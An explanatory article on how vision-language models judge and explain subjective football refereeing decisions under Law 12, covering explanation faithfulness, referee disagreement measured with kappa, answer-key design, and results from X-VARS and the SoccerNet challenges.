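# Explaining subjective rule-based decisions with vision-language models

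## What it means to explain a judgement made under a rule

A subjective rule-based decision applies a written rule whose terms need interpretation, so qualified people can reasonably reach different answers from the same facts. For example, a football referee decides whether a tackle was reckless, and a social media moderator decides whether someone posted a violent image to condemn violence or to celebrate it. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and produce text, can make such decisions and write reasons for them. An explanation is the text that a person or a system gives as the reasons for a decision. Assessing whether a VLM's explanation is good involves several separate questions, which a single tackle can illustrate.

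Suppose a winger pushes the ball past a defender near the touchline. The defender is already sliding in from the side, and his low boot arrives a moment after the ball has gone and catches the winger on the ankle. The winger goes down and gets up after a few seconds. The referee gives a free kick and shows the defender a yellow card. A VLM given a clip of the challenge also answers "yellow card", and adds: "The defender slides in late, misses the ball and catches the opponent's ankle. At that speed he disregards the danger to the opponent, so the challenge is reckless."

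That reads like something a referee would write. How much it is worth depends first on the rule.

### The wording of Law 12

Law 12 of football's rules, the International Football Association Board's *Laws of the Game 2026/27* (2026), in force since 1 July 2026, gives the opposing team a direct free kick if the referee considers a tackle careless, reckless or made with excessive force. Which of these three terms applies also determines the tackler's punishment.

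| Term | Wording in Law 12 | Sanction for the player |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | The player challenges with "a lack of attention or consideration", or "acts without precaution" | None |
| Reckless | The player "acts with disregard to the danger to, or consequences for, an opponent" | Caution (yellow card) |
| Using excessive force | The player "exceeds the necessary use of force and/or endangers the safety of an opponent" | Sending-off (red card) |

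IFAB attaches no measurement to any of these. A camera can record how fast the defender slid, how high his boot was and how long after the ball he arrived, but no speed, height or delay is defined as the point where carelessness becomes recklessness. Disregard isn't visible, so an observer has to infer it from the way the defender moves. The passage on serious foul play in IFAB's *Fouls and Misconduct* (2026), the full text of Law 12, gives more physical detail. It covers a player who lunges at an opponent from the front, the side or behind, with one leg or both, but the lunge is a red-card offence only if it involves excessive force or endangers the opponent's safety. A referee who has established that this defender came from the side with one leg must still judge whether either condition is met.

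Offside position, unlike recklessness, can be measured. A player is in that position if any part of his head, body or feet is past the halfway line and closer to the opponents' goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent. Likewise, a goal requires the whole of the ball to pass over the line. These things can be hard to measure, and replays now turn some of them into disputes about millimetres, but it is clear what has to be measured. That makes them easy to explain, because a picture can show whether the criterion was met, which it cannot do in the same way for "reckless". *X-VARS* (Held, Itani and colleagues, 2024), a study of a VLM for football refereeing, cites the semi-automated offside system that FIFA used at the 2022 World Cup, which produced a three-dimensional picture of the players so that spectators could check the position for themselves.

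A single law often contains both factual criteria and criteria that require judgement. A player in an offside position commits no offence until they become involved in play, and deciding whether they are involved can require judgement, for instance about whether an action "clearly impacts" on an opponent's ability to play the ball. IFAB distinguishes between the two kinds of decision in its protocol for video assistant referees (VARs), who review incidents on video and advise the referee on the pitch. For what the protocol calls subjective decisions, such as the intensity of a foul challenge, IFAB considers it appropriate for the referee to review the incident on the pitchside screen. For factual decisions, such as the point of contact or whether the ball went out, the VAR's information is usually enough. Under the protocol, slow motion should generally be used only for facts, and normal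 speed for intensity.

The VLM's two sentences about the tackle address both a factual question, where the boot met the ankle, and a subjective one, whether the challenge was reckless.

### Why the rule can leave several defensible answers

Legal scholars call a criterion like offside a rule and one like "reckless" a standard. ("Rule-based" in "subjective rule-based decision" has the ordinary, wider sense, which includes both.) Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards, case by case. Rules typically take more work to write, and standards tend to take more work to use, both for the person deciding how to act and for whoever judges the act later. A defender who is already sliding has to guess what the referee will count as disregard, and the referee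 has to decide a second later. An explanation of the card gives the standard its content for this tackle.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of why such content cannot all be written in advance. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) imagines a rule against vehicles in a park. A motor-car is a plain case of a vehicle, but an electric toy car shares only some of its features, and the rule-makers never had to decide whether the quiet of the park should give way to children who want to drive one. Hart calls this uncertainty at the borderline "open texture". He attributes it to rule-makers being unable to foresee every combination of facts, and therefore not having fully settled what they want. In an unclear case, the person applying the rule can only consider whether it resembles the plain case "sufficiently" in "relevant"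 respects. The conclusion is in effect a choice, though it need not be arbitrary.

Lawmakers know from the start that some subjects will produce cases too varied for a specific rule. Hart's example is the duty of reasonable care in negligence law, where a court has to weigh preventing serious harm against sacrificing other interests that deserve respect. "Reckless" works in much the same way, because defenders must be free to contest the ball and wingers should be protected from injury. A two-footed jump at knee height and a clumsy nudge are plain cases at opposite ends, and most referees would agree on how to treat each, but the late slide falls between them.

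Real fouls of this kind split referees. Held and colleagues reproduce two experts' answers about the same foul. One gave no card because the intensity was low, and the other gave a yellow because the tackle was fast and reckless. The threshold can also move between matches. *VAR was supposed to take the messy human element out of refereeing* (Karanasios, Upreti and Iannacci, 2026), an analysis of the disputes at that summer's World Cup, reports the view of FIFA's head of referees, Pierluigi Collina, that the VAR has to adjust to how the referee is handling the game, and so should allow strong contact if the referee does. On that view, the right card depends on more than the clip of the tackle shows.

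The rule still excludes some answers, and a referee can get the decision wrong. Hart illustrates this with a game that adds an official scorer. The scorer's rulings are final, but he still has a scoring rule to apply and can apply it wrongly. If the score were whatever the scorer chose, it would be a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". Football is like the game with a scoring rule. IFAB bases decisions on the "opinion of the referee" and makes those on facts connected with play final, but acknowledges in the same booklet that some decisions will inevitably be wrong. For the late slide, a yellow card is defensible, and perhaps no card is too. A red card would be hard to defend because the boot was low and the speed moderate, and a ruling of no foul would be even harder to defend.

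### How a VLM gets from video to a reason

A VLM's two main parts are usually a vision encoder, which turns images into lists of numbers, and a language model, which continues text. Held and colleagues' system shows how the two connect.

The encoder divides each video frame into small square patches and computes a list of numbers, a vector, for every patch. Take frames of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, purely for illustration. Each frame then has 16 × 16 = 256 patches, and a clip of 16 frames yields 4,096 vectors. To shorten this, Held and colleagues average in two directions. Averaging each patch position over all the frames leaves 256 vectors, which carry roughly what was where. Averaging all the patches within each frame leaves 16 vectors, which carry roughly what happened when. Joined together they make 272. In general, S patches and T frames give S + T vectors in place of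 S × T. A last step, one matrix multiplication with weights learned in training, converts each vector into the numerical form that the language model uses for words. The results are visual tokens. (A token is the unit in which a language model handles text, a word or a piece of one.)

The language model then processes the visual tokens together with the words of the question. It computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Held and colleagues trained their model on answers from more than 70 experienced referees, so its output uses referees' vocabulary. Newer VLMs are far larger and differ in how much visual detail they keep, but nearly all still write one token at a time.

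Only a small part of the picture, in a few frames, shows whether the tackler's boot touched the ball before the ankle, and averaging weakens that kind of detail. The model can still write "misses the ball" because those words are likely in an account of a late tackle.

The other consequence is that nothing in this procedure ensures that the words after "because" reflect the computation that produced "yellow card". If the verdict comes first, the model generates the reasons as a continuation of text that already contains it, and a different verdict would tend to produce different, equally fluent reasons. In X-VARS, a separate classifier picks the verdict, and its label goes into the prompt before the language model writes anything. Some VLMs write their reasoning, known as chain of thought, before the answer. That reasoning can influence the verdict, since the model processes it before answering,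 but the visual tokens also feed the verdict directly, so the written reasoning may make no difference. The stated reasons may still be the real ones, since they and the verdict are both based on the same video, but their fluency is not evidence that they are.

### Five questions about one explanation

Whether a decision is defensible hardly depends on the text that explains it. A yellow card for the late slide is one of the decisions that qualified referees could accept under Law 12, and this would still be true if the VLM had given a ridiculous reason for it, or none.

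Grounding is the match between what an explanation says happened and what the image or video shows. Suppose the VLM had written: "The defender leaves the ground with both feet and strikes the opponent's ankle, showing disregard for his safety. Reckless, yellow card." The card is as defensible as before, and "reckless" is the correct term for a yellow-card foul, but the explanation is not grounded because the defender never left the ground. Someone who read the text without watching the clip couldn't detect the error.

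An explanation can describe events accurately and still misapply the rule. One example is "The defender missed the ball and made contact with the opponent, so the challenge was reckless." A careless tackle can also miss the ball and make contact, so these facts alone don't justify a card. The explanation doesn't mention danger or the defender's disregard of it. A subtler mistake would be to excuse the defender because he did not mean to hurt anyone, since none of IFAB's three definitions requires an intention to hurt. Referees sometimes talk this way too. Held and colleagues found "intention" among the frequent terms in the explanations they collected, and a VLM that learns from such texts will probably reproduce this reasoning.

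An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what actually produced the model's decision. The VLM's original explanation describes real events and reasons soundly from them, but it could still be unfaithful. Suppose the clip continues for a second after the tackle and shows the referee reaching for his pocket, and that this gesture produced the VLM's "yellow card". With the last second removed, the verdict changes to "no card". The explanation would then be completely unfaithful, although it is consistent with both the video and Law 12. Conversely, "Yellow card, because the referee is reaching for his pocket" would be faithful and well grounded, but it would not apply Law 12 at all.

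An explanation is useful to the extent that it helps its reader decide, check or contest better, so a true and faithful explanation can still be of little use to some readers. When a defender gets a first yellow card for a tackle near the touchline, the VAR mainly needs to check whether the referee missed a red. Explaining why the tackle was worse than careless does little to help with that. The VAR needs to know why the tackle fell short of excessive force and which moment in the clip to look at. If the card is the defender's second, he is sent off, and under a change IFAB made for 2026/27, the VAR may step in if the second caution was clearly incorrect. The explanation then has to address the line between careless and reckless. The team captain, who may approach the referee about an important decision under IFAB's guidelines, probably wants to hear about that line in either case.

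Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to its reader, and an explanation with any of these faults can still be plausible. A reader without the video may well find the version with both feet off the ground more plausible than the true one, since it describes a worse tackle. Checking an explanation against the clip can reveal false events, and checking it against the text of Law 12 can reveal a misused term. An unfaithful explanation can pass both checks. To show that the verdict depended on the pocket, someone has to change the model's input and see whether the verdict changes.

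### Justification and causal account

The question about what drove the decision draws on an older distinction between justifications and causal accounts. A justification gives reasons that support a decision under the rule, while a causal account reports what brought the decision about. The VLM's original explanation is a decent justification of the yellow card, and it would be equally good if a person who had never seen the VLM's verdict had written it. But it is false as a causal account, because the verdict came from the referee's gesture.

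People's explanations have the same double character. The referee who booked the defender probably saw the tackle, felt that it was a yellow and found the words afterwards. Hart considers the possibility that judges might also decide "by hunches" and then choose a legal rule that seems to fit. He thinks some decisions may be like that, but denies that intuition by itself is a sign of pretence. A chess player moves a bishop correctly without first reciting the rule for bishops. The move is still a genuine application of the rule because the player would cite the rule if challenged, follows it in other games and objects when an opponent breaks it. A referee's quick yellow can be genuine in the same way, provided he regularly responds to disregard of danger.

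Justification seems to be enough for a single decision that a competent person checks against the clip. When a player contests a card, the video and Law 12 settle the complaint, however the model reached its verdict. But when people rely on a VLM for decisions that nobody will check so closely, they need to know which reasons drove its verdicts. Those reasons are some guide to how it will judge the next tackle, while reasons that merely fit a past verdict are not. Suppose a league wants the VLM to advise referees before they decide. No referee will have reached for a card yet, so a model whose verdicts depended on that gesture would have nothing to go on, however good its explanations had looked in trials on old broadcasts.

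Hart's test does not hold VLMs to a higher standard than referees, because it relies on conduct across many cases and doesn't require inspecting the inner workings of either. A referee with several hundred matches behind him has supplied plenty of that evidence. The comparable evidence for a VLM is how its verdict changes when someone alters the tackle, for example by raising the boot, slowing the slide or cutting off the last second of the clip. Hart says that tests for after-the-fact pretence are inherently fallible but "not inveterately so".

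## Measuring how far qualified people disagree

Suppose the VLM had answered "no card" for the late slide, and the answer key had a yellow. If fourteen out of fifteen referees would show a yellow for that tackle, the VLM has probably misjudged it. If eight would and seven wouldn't, the VLM has picked one of two defensible answers, and its mark depends on which referee wrote the key. The key alone doesn't show which case applies, so several referees have to judge the same clip independently, and someone has to measure how often they agree.

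### Thirty people and 77 incidents

In *Towards AI-Powered Video Assistant Referee System (VARS) for Association Football*, Held, Cioppa and colleagues (2024) measured how far qualified people disagree about fouls. They showed 77 incidents to 15 certified referees, who had each refereed more than 200 official matches, and to 15 footballers who had played for at least three years. Everyone saw three camera angles at once and could replay the clips, slow them down or step through them frame by frame, with no time limit. For each incident, they chose one of eight types of foul and one of four levels of severity: no offence, offence without a card, yellow card or red card. The researchers also ran VARS, a video classifier that outputs the same labels without an explanation, on the same incidents.

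| | Correct type of foul | Correct severity | Average time per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 75% | 58% | 41.5 seconds |
| Referees | 70% | 60% | 38.0 seconds |
| VARS | 60% | 51% | 0.12 seconds |

Neither difference between players and referees was statistically significant. With only 15 people in each group, though, the severity result is compatible with referees being about seven percentage points better than players, or about four points worse. Referees were more confident in their severity decisions (3.67 on a five-point scale, against 3.33 for players).

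People beat VARS on both tasks. On severity, the gap was about six incidents out of 77, and the statistical test allowed for variation between people but not for the choice of clips. People also saw more footage of each incident, watching five seconds of video at 25 frames per second while VARS received one second at 16 frames per second. In addition, VARS's training data contained only 27 red-card fouls.

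The incidents come from SoccerNet-MVFoul, a dataset that Held, Cioppa and colleagues (2023) assembled in *VARS* from 500 matches in six European leagues. One professional referee, with six years' experience and more than 300 official matches, labelled all 3,901 incidents and so supplied every "correct" answer. This referee could watch every available view at any speed, but did not see the match referee's decision. The 60% therefore measures how often the average referee agreed with this one about severity, rather than how often referees are right.

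The dataset contains only incidents for which the match referee gave a foul. The annotator labelled about one in ten of them "no offence", and Held and colleagues count these as the match referees' errors. Many probably were, since a match referee has one view and no replay. But each "no offence" label is also a case where two qualified referees disagreed.

Accuracy also has the weakness of rewarding anyone who favours the most common answer. Based on the label shares in the dataset, fouls without a card make up roughly 58% of the incidents with a definite severity label. If the 77 incidents had the same mix, someone who answered "offence, no card" every time would have scored almost as well as the referees. That person's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class, would be only 25%. On the full test set, VARS scored 46% for accuracy and 34% for balanced accuracy.

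### Agreement beyond chance

Two referees who both favour "no card" will often agree even if neither looks at the clip. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of inter-rater agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of clips on which two judges gave the same answer, and p_e is the share on which they would coincide by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. As an invented example, take two referees who each judge 100 tackles:

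| | B: no offence | B: no card | B: yellow card | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no offence | 4 | 9 | 7 | 20 |
| A: no card | 5 | 30 | 15 | 50 |
| A: yellow card | 1 | 11 | 18 | 30 |
| Total for B | 10 | 50 | 40 | 100 |

The two referees agree on 4 + 30 + 18 = 52 tackles, so p_o = 0.52. Chance agreement is the product of their rates for each label, summed over the labels, so p_e = (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.39. Kappa is then 0.13 / 0.61, or about 0.21.

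Held and colleagues found that referees agreed with each other on severity no more than players did. Kappa compares two people at a time, so they averaged it over every pair in each group (105 pairs for the 15 referees). The average was 0.213 among referees and 0.223 among players, which they describe as weak agreement.

Basic kappa counts a disagreement between "no offence" and "yellow card" the same as one between "no card" and "yellow card". Weighted versions give partial credit when the two labels are close. In the example, 40 of the 48 disagreements are between neighbouring labels, but giving those half credit raises kappa only to 0.22, because chance would also produce many disagreements of this kind.

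Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If two referees each answer "no card" for 90% of clips and "yellow card" for the rest, they will agree on 82% by chance, so an actual agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. Raw agreement is therefore worth reporting alongside kappa. *SoccerNet-FoulRet* (2026) reports both for two annotators who judged whether fouls were comparable, with 67.13% agreement and a kappa of 0.238.

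A low kappa does not show why people disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, mostly about text. It notes that kappa conflates ambiguity with unreliability, and it traces disagreement to the material, the task and the annotators. In football, a camera angle can hide the contact, a set of four labels can force a choice between two answers that both seem reasonable, and one referee can have a lower threshold for danger than another, or be tired.

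Researchers can measure unreliability by showing people some of the clips twice. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four text tasks. If referees were that inconsistent, two who read Law 12 the same way would still agree on only about three clips in four. The kappa of 0.213 reflects both this kind of inconsistency and real differences of interpretation, so not all of the disagreement is evidence that the law is vague.

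### Unanimity and the size of the panel

Held and colleagues also counted the different severity decisions each incident received. Seven of their referees officiated in the highest league of their country. They were unanimous on 16% of the incidents, gave two different answers on 56% and three on 28%. The other eight, whom the study calls referee talents, were unanimous on only 2%, with two answers on 60% and three on 38%. One incident received "no offence", "no card" and "yellow card". Some referees thought there should be no free kick because the defender had played the ball, while others thought he had still disregarded the danger to his opponent.

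The 16% depends partly on the number of judges, because full agreement becomes rarer with each extra judge even if opinion among referees stays the same. Suppose a share p of all referees would show a yellow card for some tackle and the rest would show no card. The probability that n independent referees all agree is then pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of referees | Opinion divides 95 to 5 | 80 to 20 | 60 to 40 |
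|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 68% | 52% |
| 3 | 86% | 52% | 28% |
| 7 | 70% | 21% | 3% |
| 8 | 66% | 17% | 2% |
| 15 | 46% | 4% | under 0.1% |

Even when 95% of referees hold the same view, a panel of 15 will contain a dissenter more often than not. A unanimity rate therefore means little without the number of judges, and a rate of 16% among seven referees is not comparable with one from a panel of three.

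The talents' panel had one more member, but that explains only a small part of the drop from 16% to 2%. In the table, adding an eighth judge to a panel of seven always removes less than half of the unanimous cases. The talents may have been less consistent, as one might expect from less experienced referees. But in groups this small, one or two eccentric judges can prevent unanimity on most of the clips. Average agreement between pairs is a better basis for comparison because its expected value doesn't depend on the size of the panel.

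### Three kinds of answer key

A test for a VLM needs an answer key made from judgements like these. The easiest way to make one is to take one expert's label for each clip, as in SoccerNet-MVFoul. The foul-recognition competition in *SoccerNet 2025 Challenges Results* (2025) still relied on that dataset's labels. With a key like this, a model can improve its score by learning one referee's habits. If a model reached 90% where other referees average 60%, it would be very good at predicting the annotator's labels, but it might or might not be refereeing well.

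The annotator recorded doubts about some incidents. Held and colleagues provided the label "Between" for incidents where foul and no foul were equally valid, and it covers 3.4% of the dataset. Two "Borderline" labels cover cases where either of two neighbouring sanctions would be correct. The label for no card or yellow makes up 15.2% of the severity labels, and the one for yellow or red makes up 1.7%. Held and colleagues excluded all of these clips from the severity task. Each of the 77 incidents in the human study needed a definite answer, so presumably none of them came from this group and the referees were disagreeing about incidents that the annotator had found clear.

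Another method is consensus, in which two or more experts label each clip independently and a discussion or a senior colleague settles the differences. *RefereeBench* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a senior referee, and *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of content moderation, leaves out cases that reviewers could not resolve. Adjudication at least doubles the labour, but it catches mistakes such as a missed contact or a click on the wrong button. When referees genuinely disagree about a tackle, however, the senior referee's ruling is one more opinion, and the final answer key does not record the others.

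Suppose referees split 95 to 5 on each of sixty clips and 60 to 40 on each of another forty. Two randomly chosen referees would agree on about 75% of the hundred clips. If the test's designers delete the forty hard clips, agreement rises to about 90%, even though the referees' judgments are the same as before.

Suppose two models both give the majority answer on the sixty clear clips. On the forty hard ones, model A always gives the majority answer and model B always gives the minority answer. If adjudication follows the majority, A scores 100% and B scores 60%, even though two in five referees would agree with B on each clip it was marked wrong on. If the hard clips are deleted, both models score 100%, and the test misses their disagreement on the clips that matter for learning how a model handles subjective decisions.

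The remaining option is to keep every answer, so that the answer key for a clip might be 60% yellow card and 40% no card. SoccerNet-XFoul, the dataset behind X-VARS, keeps several answers per clip. The main drawback is the time referees must spend. At 38 seconds per incident, the 15 referees in the human study spent a combined total of about twelve hours on 77 incidents, and the same panel would need more than 600 hours for all 3,901. Smaller panels take less time but give less precise estimates. If opinion divides 80 to 20, the share measured by a panel of five has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, compared with about 10 for a panel of 15.

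Keeping every judgment also keeps the mistaken ones, so a referee who missed the contact counts as much as one who saw it. And someone must decide who belongs on the panel, which Xu and Jurgens regard as a question of values as well as technique. The players in the human study matched the annotator about as often as the referees did, but a league might still not want to use the players' threshold for a yellow card.

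A sensible compromise is to train on clips with one label each, which are plentiful, and to pay a panel to label a test set of one or two hundred clips.

### Grading a model against several answers

When the answer key is a distribution, a model is scored by the distance between its probabilities and the share of referees who chose each label, rather than as right or wrong. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of measuring this distance in a competition on four text datasets, with tasks such as detecting irony and sarcasm. For unordered labels, it used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences label by label. For ordered labels, it used the Wasserstein distance, which weights misplaced probability by the number of steps it has to move.

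Severity labels are ordered, so the Wasserstein distance suits football better. Suppose 60% of referees give a yellow and 40% give no card. One model puts 60% on yellow and 40% on red, and another puts 60% on yellow and 40% on no offence. The Manhattan distance is 0.8 for both. The Wasserstein distance is 0.8 for the first model, because red is two steps from no card, and 0.4 for the second, because no offence is only one step away. This assumes that all steps are equally large, but a league may well think the step from yellow to red is larger, since a red card leaves a team a player short.

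The competition's second task was to predict each annotator's answers. The three best teams overall predicted these answers first and derived the distribution from them. Examples of an annotator's earlier answers helped the winning system a great deal, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. If that carried over to football, a referee's past decisions would be the best guide to his threshold. The gains were uneven, however. On irony, the winner got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most common answer. Leonardelli and colleagues note that the competition covered only text and that every annotator in the test data had appeared in training, so it did not test how well the systems would predict a new annotator's answers.

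A distribution of referees' answers doesn't show whether they would also accept the answer they didn't choose. If eight referees choose yellow and seven choose no card, all fifteen may find both answers acceptable and merely lean one way, or each may think the other side is wrong. In the first case a VLM can safely give either answer, while in the second the league has a real dispute about its threshold. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), which is about choosing a language model to replace human raters, distinguishes the usual forced choice from a "response set", in which people mark every answer they consider reasonable. The form of the question can change which model looks best. In an experiment with five commercial models that rated the toxicity of texts, the usual validation method selected one that performed 34%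 worse than the model selected by allowing for several reasonable answers.

Researchers can also assess directly whether the rule supports a decision. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who both work for Reddit, did this in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* for more than 193,000 moderation decisions that a model had made on Reddit content, none of which took effect. A second model received the content, the rules and the proposed decision, and judged whether the decision followed from the rules. In a representative sample, the first model's F1 score against human moderators, which is lowered by both missed violations and false alarms, was 45.7%, yet the second model rated 92.3% of its decisions defensible.

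These two figures are not really comparable, because F1 depends heavily on how rare violations are. A sample with more contested cases allows a fairer comparison. In that sample, the first model's decisions matched the moderators' in about 66% of cases (they differed in 6,760 of 19,899), while the auditing model accepted 87.3% of the first model's decisions. This 21-point gap is smaller than the gap between the earlier figures but still large. The auditing model rated the first model's decision as defensible in about four-fifths of the disagreements. In 5.8% of the sample, the first model and the moderator made the same decision, but the auditing model classified it as unsupported by any rule.

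O'Herlihy and Català then re-audited 37,286 of the decisions under three versions of one community's rules, ranging from brief to detailed. With more detailed rules, the share of cases in which the opposite decision was also defensible fell by 10.8 percentage points. This suggests that a platform can reduce some disagreement by writing more detailed rules, whereas adding moderators would only measure the disagreement more precisely. All of these results rely on a language model to classify decisions as defensible. A panel of moderators could check the model's classifications by marking every decision they would accept for a few hundred of the same posts.

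## Choosing how the system decides and explains

A league with an answer key still has to choose how to produce the verdict and the reasons for it. One model can do both, or a classifier can pick the card and a language model can write the explanation. The order also matters, because reasons generated after the verdict can't have influenced it.

Held and colleagues present X-VARS (2024) as the first VLM designed to explain refereeing decisions. Its language model is now several generations old, but they documented each part of the design, so the system is still a good example of what these choices involve.

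### How X-VARS was put together

Held and colleagues needed referees' reasons to train a model to give its own, but no public dataset had them. Over three months, more than 70 referees, who had officiated 655 matches on average, wrote answers to questions about clips of fouls. They could write in German, French, English or Spanish. ChatGPT-3.5 translated the answers into English, and another referee checked the translations. The dataset, SoccerNet-XFoul, contains about 22,000 question-answer pairs, with about 25 words per answer.

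There were four questions, and Held and colleagues trained X-VARS on only two of them: whether the incident was a foul and which card it deserved, each followed by "Why?". The other two were whether the defender had stopped a promising attack or a goal-scoring opportunity, and whether the referee could have played advantage. Answering those requires guessing what would have happened next.

Referees received clips at random so that several might judge the same incident, but each question about an incident has only 1.5 answers on average. If every question has at least one answer, at least about half have exactly one, and for those the data can't show whether a second referee would have disagreed.

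Training had two stages. In the first, Held and colleagues adapted the vision encoder, CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. They expected the original CLIP to produce nearly the same numbers for any two football clips, which would leave the language model with little information to tell a trip from a shove. So they trained CLIP further, together with two small classifiers, one for the type of foul and one for its severity, on labels they had collected from one professional referee for SoccerNet-MVFoul. This took nine hours on a single graphics processor.

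In the second stage, they froze the encoder and both classifiers. They used the referees' answers to train the layer that converts visual vectors into the language model's format, along with about 1% of the language model's layers. Training took only two hours on two processors because they started from Video-ChatGPT, a general VLM whose conversion layer had already learned from 100,000 video-text pairs.

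The language model receives the question, the visual tokens, and labels for the type of foul and its severity. In use, the two labels come from the classifiers. During training, Held and colleagues used the true labels instead, because the classifiers' mistakes would have paired wrong labels with the referees' explanations, which might have disrupted the model's training. The drawback is that the language model was never trained on a wrong label. If the labels are always right, copying them is an easy way to reduce training error, and a model that learns to copy them will also copy the classifiers' mistakes.

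Held and colleagues argue that disagreement among referees limits how much X-VARS copies its classifier's labels. One referee gave the labels and others gave the answers, so the two sometimes conflicted in training, and copying the label did not always produce the training answer. X-VARS departed from its classifier's severity label in about a quarter of cases, but that alone does not show what it relied on instead.

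### One clip from video to text

In one of Held and colleagues' examples, a defender holds an attacker's arm while both fight for the ball. A referee answered that this deserved no card because the hold was brief and not unsportsmanlike.

X-VARS takes 16 frames, eight from before the foul and eight from after. The encoder turns them into vectors. X-VARS averages one set of these vectors over the whole clip and passes the result to the two classifiers, which presumably output "holding" and "offence, no card" for this clip. It condenses the other set into visual tokens. The language model then receives the question "What card would you give? Why?", the two labels and the visual tokens, and writes that there should be no card because the defender is "holding onto the attacker's jersey" but is not being unsportsmanlike or risking an injury.

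Held and colleagues also trained a version without labels in the prompt. On the same clip, it also answered "no card", but explained that the defender had "pushed the attacker in the back with low intensity". The verdict matched the referee's, but the push did not happen. Holding is one of the less common fouls in the data, and the visual tokens apparently didn't convey it clearly enough. In the full version, the label identified the foul as holding. No label specified what the defender was holding, and the full version wrote "jersey" where the referee had written "arm".

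A separate classifier needs only labels for training, and these are much cheaper than written answers. Developers can also test it before the system generates any text. But it can give the language model only the information that the labels cover.

### What the scores imply about red cards

Held and colleagues scored X-VARS's decisions by asking it about each test clip and having ChatGPT-3.5 extract the decision from its answer. They could not do this for the type of foul because most of the explanations did not mention one.

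| | Severity accuracy | Severity balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VARS, 2023 version, several camera views | 43% | 34% |
| X-VARS's classifier alone, one view | 52% | 35% |
| X-VARS's written answer, one view | 62% | 35% |

The language model raised the accuracy of the classifier's verdicts by ten points but left their balanced accuracy unchanged. Held and colleagues don't report scores for individual classes, but given these totals, the model must have done better on common classes and lost as much on less common ones.

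The class sizes in the training data can be estimated from the counts in *SoccerNet-FoulRet*, which reuses the same fouls. Excluding the ambiguous labels, about 57% are offences without a card, 28% yellow cards, 13% no offence and 1% red cards. The table below uses the same mix for the test clips, which is an assumption. The figures in its last two columns are invented, but they reproduce all four reported totals.

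| | Share of clips | Classifier gets right | Language model gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offence | 13% | 30% | 5% |
| Offence, no card | 57% | 64% | 85% |
| Yellow card | 28% | 40% | 45% |
| Red card | 1% | 6% | 5% |
| Accuracy | | 52% | 62% |
| Balanced accuracy | | 35% | 35% |

Other combinations of class accuracies fit too, but X-VARS is not good at red cards in any of them. A balanced accuracy of 35% means that the accuracies for the four classes add up to 140%. Even if X-VARS got every no-card foul right, only 40 percentage points would remain for the other three classes. It would also have to recognise about 15% of the yellow cards to reach 62% overall, which leaves an accuracy of at most 25% for red cards.

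With this mix, a system that always answered "no card" would score 57%, so X-VARS's 62% is less impressive than it looks. Referees scored a similar 60% in the human study, but on different clips, so the comparison doesn't show that X-VARS judges as well as they do. A VAR mainly wants to know about missed red cards, and X-VARS would usually give a fluent explanation of why such a foul deserved a lesser punishment. Twenty referees rated its explanations almost as highly as those of other referees.

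The labels in the prompt helped with uncommon classes. Without them, balanced accuracy was 29%, and X-VARS never predicted that there was no foul.

### Foul recognition since X-VARS

The SoccerNet competition of 2025 ranked its 24 foul-recognition teams by balanced accuracy, averaged over type and severity. These are four of the results in *SoccerNet 2025 Challenges Results*:

| System | Severity accuracy | Severity balanced accuracy | Combined score |
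|---|---|---|---|
| First place: trained video classifier | 38.9% | 56.1% | 52.2% |
| Third place: general VLM with a detailed prompt | 47.1% | 55.9% | 49.3% |
| Organisers' baseline | 47.5% | 34.5% | 37.0% |
| 21st place: GPT-4o with similar past fouls | 25.8% | 17.8% | 31.7% |

The winning classifier, from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, has much higher balanced accuracy than X-VARS but much lower plain accuracy, so it catches more of the rare cases and makes more mistakes about ordinary fouls. The comparison is inexact because the hidden test clips differ from those used for X-VARS. Still, no team in 2025 exceeded 55% plain accuracy on severity. Which trade-off is better depends on the use. A VAR might accept several false alarms for each red card the system finds that the referee missed, but a referee who wanted advice on every foul would soon stop using it.

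The winner outputs labels and no reasons. The third-place team prompted a general VLM to act as an expert referee and write out its reasoning, without training it on the competition's fouls. On severity, it finished 0.2 points behind the winner but got noticeably more of the ordinary cases right. It was weaker on the type of foul. For a league that wants explanations, the third-place result is the more important one from that year, because the model produced written reasoning without training from 70 referees.

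In 2026 the organisers replaced the foul contest, and foul recognition became one of 14 categories in a multiple-choice test, alongside categories such as jersey numbers, camera switches and match facts (Cioppa, Giancola and colleagues, 2026, *SoccerNet 2026 Challenges Results*). The best team used a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and answered 98.0% of 500 questions correctly. Random choice among the four options would give 25%.

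This score covers all question categories, so accuracy on fouls could be lower. If the categories were the same size, about 36 questions would be about fouls, and if all ten of the winner's mistakes were among them, its accuracy on fouls would be 72%. Picking the right option for a foul question is also a different task from deciding on a card for an unfamiliar tackle, and each question allows only one correct answer, even where referees might disagree. Still, the result suggests that general models with good preparation have become the strongest option for football video. The second-placed team also built on a general model, Claude.

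Tackles are still hard to detect. In another part of the 2026 competition, teams had to spot actions on the ball and identify the player responsible. Every team did worst on tackles, which were the rarest action and among those most often hidden behind other players. Most of the systems were specialised video models, but a VLM works from the same footage.

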